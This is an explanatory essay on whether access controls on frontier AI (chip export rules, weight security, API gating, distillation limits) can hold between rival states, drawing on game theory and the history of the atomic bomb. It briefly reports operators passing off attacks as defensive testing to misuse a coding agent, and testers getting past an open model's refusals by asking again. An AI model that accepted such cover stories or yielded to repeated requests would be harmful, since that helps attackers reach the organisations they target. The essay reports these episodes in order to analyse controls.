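# Whether access controls on frontier AI can hold across borders and between rival states

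## What access controls on frontier AI restrict, and what it means for them to hold

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 these include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, which write text and computer code, interpret images and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. An access control is any rule or technical barrier that limits who can obtain or use such a model, or obtain what is needed to build one. Governments impose some controls through export law, and developers impose others through their terms of service and security measures. The models are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help someone repair the flaw or break in through it.

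The United States extended export controls to AI in stages, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). From October 2022 it tightened its restrictions on advanced chips bound for China. In January 2025 it extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced models, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, but rescinded that rule four months later. In June 2026 it enforced export controls against the use of a running model for the first time. These measures bind only those within reach of American law, so a Chinese developer can undo their effect without breaking any rule by publishing an equally good model.

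### The points of control

Building a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, wired together in a data centre that the developer owns or rents. The developer uses them to run a training program that repeatedly adjusts the model's weights until the model performs well. It also needs engineers who know how to select the data and keep the training run from failing. Once training ends, the developer can either keep the weights and sell use of the model over a network (a closed model) or publish them for anyone to download and run (an open-weight model). Access controls can restrict the chips, the rented computing power, the weights, the service, the answers it returns, or the engineers' know-how.

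Chips can't be copied like files, because making them takes a very advanced factory and lithography machines, which print the circuits onto silicon. Leakage, the spread of a controlled technology despite the control, therefore means goods crossing borders through smuggling or resale via a third country. Buyers can also use larger numbers of weaker chips that no rule covers, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment by the researcher Belfield that the chip controls have been "mostly successful" despite documented re-export. It adds that their leverage depends on chip supply staying concentrated, and it names lithography as a control point earlier in the supply chain.

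A developer who cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them. Remote access means using chips or models in another country over a network, without owning them. It can leak through an ordinary commercial contract, perhaps in the name of a subsidiary in an unrestricted country, without anything being copied. The owner of the machines can end the rental at any time, but cannot take back a model the customer has already trained on them.

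Weights are the easiest of these things to copy. The Chinese company Moonshot AI offers *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a model of 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), for download. At one byte per parameter, that is about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Developers lose control of weights when someone steals them or when they lawfully publish them, and in both cases the loss is permanent. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that after release the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. Hardware still limits the holder, since a model of this size needs many chips to run. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a division of the world into a "Compute North" with chips for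 training, a "Compute South" with chips for running models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives customers access through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests. It can check who customers are, filter their requests and shut them out. Leakage here means that someone gains access under a false name or for a false purpose. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Chinese state-sponsored operators passed off their work as defensive security testing and used the company's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. Such users can use the model but don't get a copy of it, so closing their accounts ends the leak. Identifying which users to shut out is the hard part. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreigners from two models,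 the company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice and switched the models off for everyone.

A model's abilities can also leak through its answers. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. A competitor can collect those outputs through accounts that look like any other customer's. The copy is partial, and the competitor still needs its own model to train. Distillation also undermines any rule that applies only above a set amount of training computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who list distillation among several ways around such a threshold. A developer can also enlarge a model after training it below the limit, fine-tune an existing one, or shift computation from training to use.

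Know-how moves more slowly than a file because people have to carry it or learn it, but no authority can take it back. It leaks through published papers, hiring and emigration. The United States long gained from this movement but now gains less. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017.

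Estimates by the research group Epoch AI suggest how much know-how and distillation together might make up for missing chips. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150 on Epoch's capability index, with about one eleventh of the training computation. Epoch marks its estimate of GPT-5's training computation as speculative, and the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from good engineering and how much from distillation. If the ratio is even roughly right, following the frontier takes far less computation than leading it.

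### Three aims that one control may serve or miss

Officials often defend the same control on different grounds. One is denial, in which a state or bloc keeps a technology from a rival that wants it. Another is keeping the technology from third parties such as criminals, who may well endanger the rival state too. A third is mutual restraint, in which rivals each limit what they build, release or pass on. A state can practise denial alone, but mutual restraint requires verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. In practice, a control can serve one of these aims without serving the others.

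Chip export rules are a case of denial, and they can keep a rival short of chips without stopping criminals from using the rival's models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing power in 2025 than the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. The shortage is real, though the export rules may account for only part of it. But several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which criminals in any country can download. When AISI tested one such model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks, it occasionally refused, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

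Gated release has the opposite pattern. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019, and in 2026 Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations, so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes three groups that now seek such early access: governments, independent evaluators and defenders of computer systems. Gated release can work for a time. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 British and American government testers tried Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the worst outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. Criminals therefore could not yet download a model with that ability. But gated release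 does not slow a rival's own development, and Moonshot had released a successor by November.

Criminals could still misuse AI even if Washington and Beijing agreed to cap the size of future training runs and both complied. Every model published before the agreement would remain in circulation, and its safeguards would be as easy to remove as before.

Denying others access to a technology can also defeat the purpose of restricting it, by prompting them to build their own. For years the United States degraded the civilian signal of its GPS satellites, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the power to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, though an ally, did not trust US assurances and built Galileo, while China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. Although the United States could withhold its own signal throughout,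 the number of suppliers grew.

### A test for whether a control holds

It is more useful to judge an access control by how long it delays the excluded party, what it costs, and whether other suppliers keep to it than by whether it prevents all leakage. Some leakage is almost certain, and no control ever tried would meet that standard.

The delay runs from the day permitted users get the technology to the day the excluded party has something comparable in useful quantity. Its length depends on which ability is compared. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on a broad set of tests. AISI found the same model five months behind on short hacking tasks and more than seven on a long simulated break-in. The figures don't conflict, because they measure different abilities, so anyone who says a control delayed a rival by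 some number of months has to name the ability they mean.

A harder problem is that the control may not have caused all of a rival's lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between each open-weight release and the first public closed model with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese firm Moonshot, came 64 days behind. Ergo came 175 days behind, though its maker, Amazon, is an American company that no export rule keeps from buying chips. Firms differ in effort and in what they choose to publish, so the comparison does not prove that the chip rules have no effect, but it does show that the Chinese lag is not a direct measure of that effect. The effect of the control is the difference between the lag with it and the lag without it. Nobody observes the lag without it, so that has to be inferred, for instance from the rival's pace before the control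 began.

How much delay is enough depends on the aim. AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, and a few months may be enough for an organisation that uses them to patch its systems. But a policy meant to keep a rival's military behind for a decade would achieve little if it gained only a few months.

Both the excluded party and the state that imposes access controls can lose from them. For the excluded party, the relevant figure is how much more an alternative costs, and with AI models, an alternative can cost less for someone willing to wait. AISI calculates that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that got equally far and appeared less than seven months later. The controlling state loses sales and some of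 its allies' trust. Woodward and Rogoyski draw a general rule from the literature on economic coercion: "Coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it." Those who leave buy from another supplier or become suppliers themselves.

### Other suppliers

In export law, foreign availability means that a supplier outside the control offers a comparable product. US regulations, as published online in the government's eCFR, set four criteria for it. The item must be available in fact, meaning that the country in question makes it or can get it from a third country. It must come from a source outside American jurisdiction. Its quality must be comparable in function, performance and other key respects. There must also be enough of it to make the control ineffective, which for a country on the controlled list means enough to meet its military needs.

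The quantity criterion made sense for machine tools and computers, because a foreign factory might make ten a year when an army needed a thousand. Published weights meet it almost immediately, since one download can be copied any number of times and only the chips to run the copies remain scarce. The dispute over models is therefore almost entirely about quality, including whether a model three months behind counts as comparable.

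The president may keep a control on national security grounds despite a finding of foreign availability, but must then actively pursue negotiations with the governments of the other supplier countries. If the talks lead to a lasting agreement, the result is something like a supplier regime, a group of exporting states that agree on what to withhold and from whom. Each member normally enforces the common list through its own licences, so the regime is only as strict as its least strict member. International Business-Government Counsellors, a trade consultancy, traces American interest in such groups to the years after the Second World War, when U.S. officials saw that restrictions on trade with the Soviet Union would fail if other countries freely sold the same goods. The U.S. Code still favors this approach, describing multilateral export controls as the most effective kind and unilateral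 controls on items widely available abroad as generally less effective.

Very few states would have to keep a limit on frontier AI, since Woodward and Rogoyski put the American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about ninety per cent. Many more firms would have to keep it. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. A regime would rely on Beijing to hold every one of the Chinese firms to the terms, and if Beijing did not join, none of them would be covered.

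### The position in December 2026

The strongest closed models are American, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with a score of 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a level that a public Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, using a different index, had found an average gap of four months in the first part of the year. Both governments have moved to control models as well as hardware, the United States with its June order to Anthropic and China with a draft in October. The draft would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of export bans and restrictions, including technologies for large models and computing clusters, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The list also includes chip design,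 according to Global Times's *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but it leaves out access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), and exempts AI technology that is already public as open source.

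## The strategic logic of restraint between rivals

Mutual restraint lasts only while both sides prefer keeping the limit to breaking it. Game theorists analyse this choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if both break it than if both keep it. Here the players are two states, and the agreement might cap the size of training runs or forbid publishing certain model weights.

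*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models each state's security in the AI race as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure. This explains why neither stops first, but not why both would want to stop. If the multiple is below one, the formula implies that two equally matched states both become more secure as both gain capability. The benefit of stopping together has to come from something outside the formula, such as avoiding the cost of the race or a danger that threatens both. The paper's example of a shared danger is misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend.

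### When keeping a limit pays

Suppose a state earns 5 points in any period when it alone breaks the limit (the temptation payoff, T), 3 when both states keep it (the reward, R) and 1 when both break it (the punishment, P). If the states meet only once, each does better by breaking the limit. If they meet repeatedly, each also has to consider what its rival will do next. Assume that each state keeps the limit until the other breaks it, then breaks it in every later period.

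The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a point earned next period. It reflects both a government's patience and the chance that the contest will continue. A state that keeps the limit earns 3 points in every period, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A state that breaks it earns 5 points once and 1 point in every later period, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the limit is at least as good when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which here is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

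Meeting that condition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each side expects the other to cheat, cheating is still the best choice for both. Restraint also breaks down if both sides know which round will be the last. Since nothing deters cheating in that round, nothing deters it in the round before, and so on back to the first.

So far the victim has noticed the breach after one period. If it takes n periods, the cheat earns 5 points in each of them before dropping to 1, and the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 0.5, meaning that a payoff n periods from now must count for at least half as much as the same payoff today.

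| Periods a breach stays unseen | Lowest discount factor that supports restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

If an undetected breach wins the contest for good, even the most patient state does better by cheating, because it earns 5 points in every period instead of 3. Restraint can be the better choice only if the rival might catch the breach in time. Suppose the rival catches it after one period with probability q, and the cheat otherwise wins. Keeping the limit is then worthwhile only if the discount factor, δ, times q is at least 0.5. A very patient state must therefore expect its rival to catch at least about half of such breaches for restraint to be worthwhile, and with a discount factor of 0.84 the figure rises to about 60 per cent.

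The time available to catch a breach may also shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier development between a leader and a follower six months behind. Both keep acquiring chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster either could advance by secretly resuming work. The follower would need 12 months to catch the halted leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years later. Once this catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

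Gan takes the inputs from a scenario and does not offer them as estimates, so the dates deserve little weight. The mechanism, in which a growing stock of chips shortens the warning time, is more useful because it suggests that a pause would last longer if it also limited new chips.

### The number of holders

An agreement between two governments may protect a secret that many companies and laboratories hold. Suppose each holder of a secret, such as a set of weights, has a 10 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that two holders both keep it for the year is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. For ten holders, it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. To do as well as the pair, each of the ten would have to cut its risk to about 2 per cent. The risk also accumulates over time, so two holders have only about a 35 per cent chance of keeping the secret for five years.

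This arithmetic assumes that the holders leak independently, but often they won't. Ten companies may rely on the same cloud provider or the same flawed software, and one intelligence service may target them all. Shared weaknesses make leaks more likely to happen together, so for the same individual risk, the chance of a year with no leak is higher than 35 per cent. If all ten always leaked together, it would be 90 per cent. Other links between holders make things worse. A company may guard a secret less carefully when it knows nine others have it, which raises the individual risk. And after one holder publishes, the others have less reason to hold back.

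### Inspections that reveal too little or too much

A state that does not intend to cheat may still have good reasons to refuse the monitoring that would catch a breach in time. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a state that might arm and a rival that watches it. A deal between them can hold only if the rival is likely enough to detect a breach, but does not gain such a military advantage from what it learns that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, and the two states go on arming even though each would have been better off with a deal.

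In the model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing else of military value, however tempting it is to cheat. With good enough monitoring, the rival sees a breach at once and can respond just as it would have without a deal, so it loses nothing by agreeing. This is consistent with the repeated game, where no amount of patience could deter a breach that nobody saw.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors. Britain refused inspections, partly because its stocks of war material had run so low that its safety depended on other countries not knowing. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still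 obstructed inspections. The office that had concealed the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow.

The superpowers' talks on medium-range missiles are the most informative case because they failed and then succeeded over the same weapons. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, but later concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. It then proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987, but the Soviet Union also had a new leader by then, so the better inspection scheme may not fully explain the agreement.

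### Telling military from civilian use

How intrusive inspections must be, and how much they reveal, depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates weapons technologies on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how it is made, where it is deployed and how fast it can be converted from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. An inspector who examines a widely used technology learns about much more than the item the agreement covers.

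| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range rockets after 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships: agreements that each side checked with its own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons: no agreement |

Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" in which states need close inspection to detect cheating but cannot risk what it would expose. Their study covers 24 technologies, some split into periods, for a total of 29 episodes. Five fall in the dead zone, and they produced only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification. Vaynman and Volpe count 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, but they assigned the ratings themselves and knew how each negotiation had ended.

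The two studies give different reasons why the superpowers could limit long-range missiles in the 1970s after failing in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that military missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because the military now put its missiles in buried silos while the space programmes still used open launch pads. If the satellites explain the agreement, limits on AI may need better sensors. If the silos explain it, developers and armed forces could make AI limits easier to check through how they build and deploy their systems.

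### What the two theories predict for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Whatever makes an AI system military is likely to be buried in its code, and access to that code could expose other weapons and commercial products. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors with access to a general-purpose model might learn a great deal about the rest of a country's forces, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example through separate hardware or digital marks. Such a deal could work only if any advantage a member gained in secret was short-lived and limited. In the repeated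 game, these conditions correspond to how long a breach goes undetected and how much the violator gains from it.

Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar impact, because warships are large and look different from civilian ships. They do not discuss AI, but by the same reasoning, states should find it easier to agree to limit chips and data centres, which outsiders can locate and count, than weights or training methods.

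By December 2026 the United States and China had no verified limit on frontier models, as one would expect from both theories. This is weak evidence, since the technology is young and the two governments may not have wanted a limit. The attack campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 is stronger evidence. The hackers' cover story of defensive testing worked even though Anthropic ran the model and could see their requests, and a foreign inspector would see much less than Anthropic did.

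One reason to doubt the dead-zone prediction is that it extrapolates beyond the data. Vaynman and Volpe excluded components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve other weapons. Their later chapter describes AI as this kind of enabling technology, so none of the 29 episodes resembles frontier AI very closely.

An agreement could also avoid having to separate military from civilian uses by capping the size of all training runs, whatever their purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers, who could have made armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, at an enormous cost to their economies. A cap on training runs would cost less, since existing models would stay in use. Inspectors would need to count chips and audit data centres, as in current proposals for a pause, but they would not have to judge what a model was for. Developers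 could still evade the cap in the ways that weaken any computing threshold, including distillation.

### Why the leader restricts and the follower publishes

In the repeated game, both states have the same payoffs, but the state that is ahead in AI and the state that is behind often want different rules. In Gan's example, the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. The leader stays ahead longer if it cuts off some of that flow. In the model, no knowledge flows from the follower to the leader, so a follower that publishes its work does not help the leader advance.

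Publication can also bring the follower commercial gains. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes open release as a way for developers to cut costs or enter markets where customers care most about price. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that on one online marketplace, the split between open and closed models shifts with their relative prices and capabilities. A good free model can therefore take customers from a leader that charges for access. But both papers are about companies, and a government shares the benefit only if it values its companies' foreign users or its rival's lost sales.

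Open release by a follower also limits what the leader can achieve by waiting. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) describes a leading laboratory that can publish a new model at once, give defenders a head start or withhold the model from everyone, with a penalty for each round of delay. The defenders' advantage lasts as long as the head start. In the paper, the laboratory sets that length, but in practice a rival can cut it short. If a follower publishes a comparable model after four months, a head start planned for a year ends then.

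These incentives can change. A follower that catches up has knowledge worth protecting, and publishing it then helps its rival. China's October draft of new export restrictions on AI would fit such a change, although other motives could explain it.

A leader might also offer to share discoveries in return for the follower's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models a deal in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower gives up the most dangerous line of research. The shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to honour the deal. Regular payments of money would not work, because a leader that got far enough ahead would have no reason to keep paying, and the follower would foresee this and refuse. When the prize for finishing first is large, the deal works only if the gap between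 the two is neither too small nor too large. Such a deal is hard to combine with denial, because the leader would be sharing some of the knowledge that export controls are meant to withhold.

### Withholding from third parties

Rivals that cannot agree to limit themselves may still agree to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that advanced AI is unlikely to end the great powers' vulnerability to each other's nuclear weapons. He is more worried that it could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Those weapons would threaten both rivals, and neither gains much strategically by helping such groups get them.

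In the repeated game, this lowers the temptation to break the limit. If breaking it alone earns 3.2 points instead of 5, and the other payoffs stay the same, the discount factor required to sustain restraint falls from 0.5 to about 0.09. Everyone can also see when a developer breaches the limit by publishing its weights, but a secret sale or a theft is much harder to spot.

A state that breaks mutual restraint by publishing a dangerous model's weights is hard to punish. Nobody can recall the weights, and a rival that retaliated by publishing its own dangerous model would endanger itself. The penalty would have to come from elsewhere, such as trade. The state that is behind in AI also has commercial reasons for open release, which increase its temptation to publish.

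The Cold War offers some precedent for restraint between rivals. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) describes arms control as partly a joint effort by the superpowers to contain challenges to their dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other. Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean.

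### Where real rivals differ from the model

Divisions within a state can make an arms control agreement easier to reach, but they can also weaken it. Coe and Vaynman report that in the 1980s the Soviet political leadership overruled the military's objections to missile inspections after concluding that the objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, n in the repeated game should run until the victim responds, which may be long after its intelligence services notice the breach.

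The payoffs are also uncertain. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims that governments pursue in negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage. He finds that they often pursue several at once, as the Nixon administration did with the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A single payoff for "both keep the limit" does not capture these different aims. Each side may also misjudge the other's payoffs. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons, when the regime was largely protecting itself from a coup.

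Evidence of cheating can be ambiguous. A sudden jump in the capabilities of a rival's models might come from a secret training run or from better engineering within the rules. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished anyway.

Repeated games also start each round afresh, whereas AI developers carry over what they have learned. Stafford and Trager criticise earlier arms race models for this reason. A state caught cheating after a year may lose its rival's cooperation, but it keeps the year's research. Its payoff after discovery could therefore stay above 1, so deterring the breach would take more patience than the basic calculation implies.

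Finally, the lead can change hands. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models competition between two AI developers. When a release costs 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of annual revenue, the lead changes eight to twelve times a year, and when it costs 4 to 6 per cent, two or three times. If the lead passed between states like this, neither could count on benefiting from a rule that favoured the leader, and both might accept one that treated them alike. But Gan finds that closely matched rivals have less time to respond to cheating. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. For now, the lead changes more between companies than between countries, since American developers overtake one another but the strongest models are still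 American.

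## The United States, the Soviet Union and the spread of nuclear weapons

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and tried to keep the technology from the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb four years later. In the 1960s, when each could already destroy the other, the two governments negotiated a treaty to keep the bomb from almost every other country. The treaty is still in force, and nine states have nuclear weapons today.

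### Wartime secrecy and its leaks

A bomb needs several kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, so a state must either separate it or irradiate uranium in a reactor to make plutonium. The Manhattan Project, which the United States ran with Britain and Canada during the Second World War, kept its designs and production methods secret. Its director, General Leslie Groves, also bought up uranium ore. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves's purchasing organisation came to control 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. Keeping the bomb from other states therefore depended on three governments, their ore suppliers and every scientist who knew the designs.

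Parts of the secret got out before the bomb project had properly begun. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes a paper published in 1940 by the physicist Rudolf Peierls on how to calculate a bomb's critical mass, the least material that will sustain an explosive chain reaction. Two Soviet physicists used it to calculate that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on a secret British report that judged a bomb feasible. Moscow did not act on the report at first. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap.

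Britain's programme remained the weak point. Soviet intelligence struggled for several years to recruit sources inside the American project, and another account from the Atomic Heritage Foundation describes Britain as Moscow's main source on it for part of that time. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team, moved to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1944. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb followed that design. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that historians identified a fourth spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019.

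American and British codebreakers exposed Fuchs in the late 1940s by deciphering his handlers' wartime messages. A British court sentenced him in March 1950, more than eight years after the first report reached Moscow. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that year that about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the secret in a given year, the chance of a year without a leak would be about 22 per cent.

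### How much time the controls bought

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union are fairly close. Dean put it at one to two years, according to the 1950 news report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, quoted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), said one or two years at most. The former British ambassador Rodric Braithwaite, in History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs's contribution. The agreement between Dean and Flerov makes their estimates somewhat more credible, because Dean had reason to stress the damage and Flerov to stress Soviet skill.

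The stolen designs saved less time than they might have because Soviet scientists still had to test them and build everything themselves. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, could not tell his colleagues where his information came from. He steered them towards promising lines of research, and they worked out the results independently (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995).

By these estimates, perfect secrecy might have delayed the Soviet test from August 1949 to 1950 or 1951. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much delay the controls did achieve, but the uranium purchases probably mattered more than the secrecy. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its ore. Its investigators found 100 tons of uranium oxide in occupied Germany, which Kurchatov said saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Prospectors then found large deposits in the Soviet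 zone of Germany. By 1951 the project employed over 600,000 people, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. Kurchatov had originally aimed for a bomb in 1947, and Gordin counts the uranium shortage among the main causes of delay.

The shortage could not last, because uranium turned out to be fairly common once governments looked for it. Groves's near-monopoly covered only the deposits found when uranium was used mainly as a yellow pigment.

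American forecasters did not know how long their lead would last. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the probable date of a Soviet test, and Groves had told Congress that it might take 20 years. Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. Groves knew about the uranium monopoly, which suggested a long delay, and he knew more than anyone else about Soviet espionage, but he seems to have left the espionage out of his calculations. He also underestimated how much of the ruined Soviet economy Stalin would commit to the bomb.

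The United States detected the first Soviet test within days, when an Air Force plane collected radioactive dust over the Pacific. The American monopoly had lasted 49 months. The Soviet Union took longer to acquire bombs in useful numbers, and did not test a second bomb until September 1951.

### The 1946 Act and the break with Britain

The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 tightened controls after the most valuable secrets had already leaked. It classified nearly all information about making bombs and bomb materials and barred officials from sharing it with any foreign government. Roosevelt had promised Churchill that nuclear cooperation would continue after the war, but most members of Congress did not know this when they voted.

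The Act therefore had little effect on what the Soviet Union already knew, but it shut out an ally whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Britain restarted its own programme, brought Fuchs into it, and tested a bomb in October 1952. Congress relaxed the law in 1954 and again in 1958, when close cooperation resumed. The Act may have slowed Britain by some years, but it left the United States with less say over how Britain used its weapons.

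### The failure of the Baruch Plan

The United States also offered mutual restraint. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, endorsed a plan for an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear facility. The plan's drafters thought an agency that only policed others would not know enough to recognise a threat, according to an account by the Los Alamos National Laboratory.

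Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added punishment for violators and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages, as the controls came into force. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Washington would not surrender the bomb until it could be sure that nobody else was building one, because the American army was demobilising quickly while Soviet troops remained in Europe.

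Moscow wanted the steps in the opposite order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on making, holding and using nuclear weapons, followed by measures to check that states obeyed it. He refused to give up the veto, which protected the Soviet Union in an organisation where most members sided with the United States. Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov called the American plan a way to preserve the US nuclear monopoly. In November he and Stalin agreed to offer permanent inspections, but under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

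Each side asked the other to take the larger risk first. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its research under Baruch's terms while American bombs still existed. Gromyko's terms would have required the United States to destroy its bombs without any way to detect a secret Soviet project. Ten of the twelve members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's proposals in December 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted.

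Baruch's manner made matters worse. Time's *Atomic Age*, a report from that winter, describes him giving Gromyko three days to agree. But better diplomacy would probably not have secured an agreement. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its policies without outside control. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

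### The treaty against further spread

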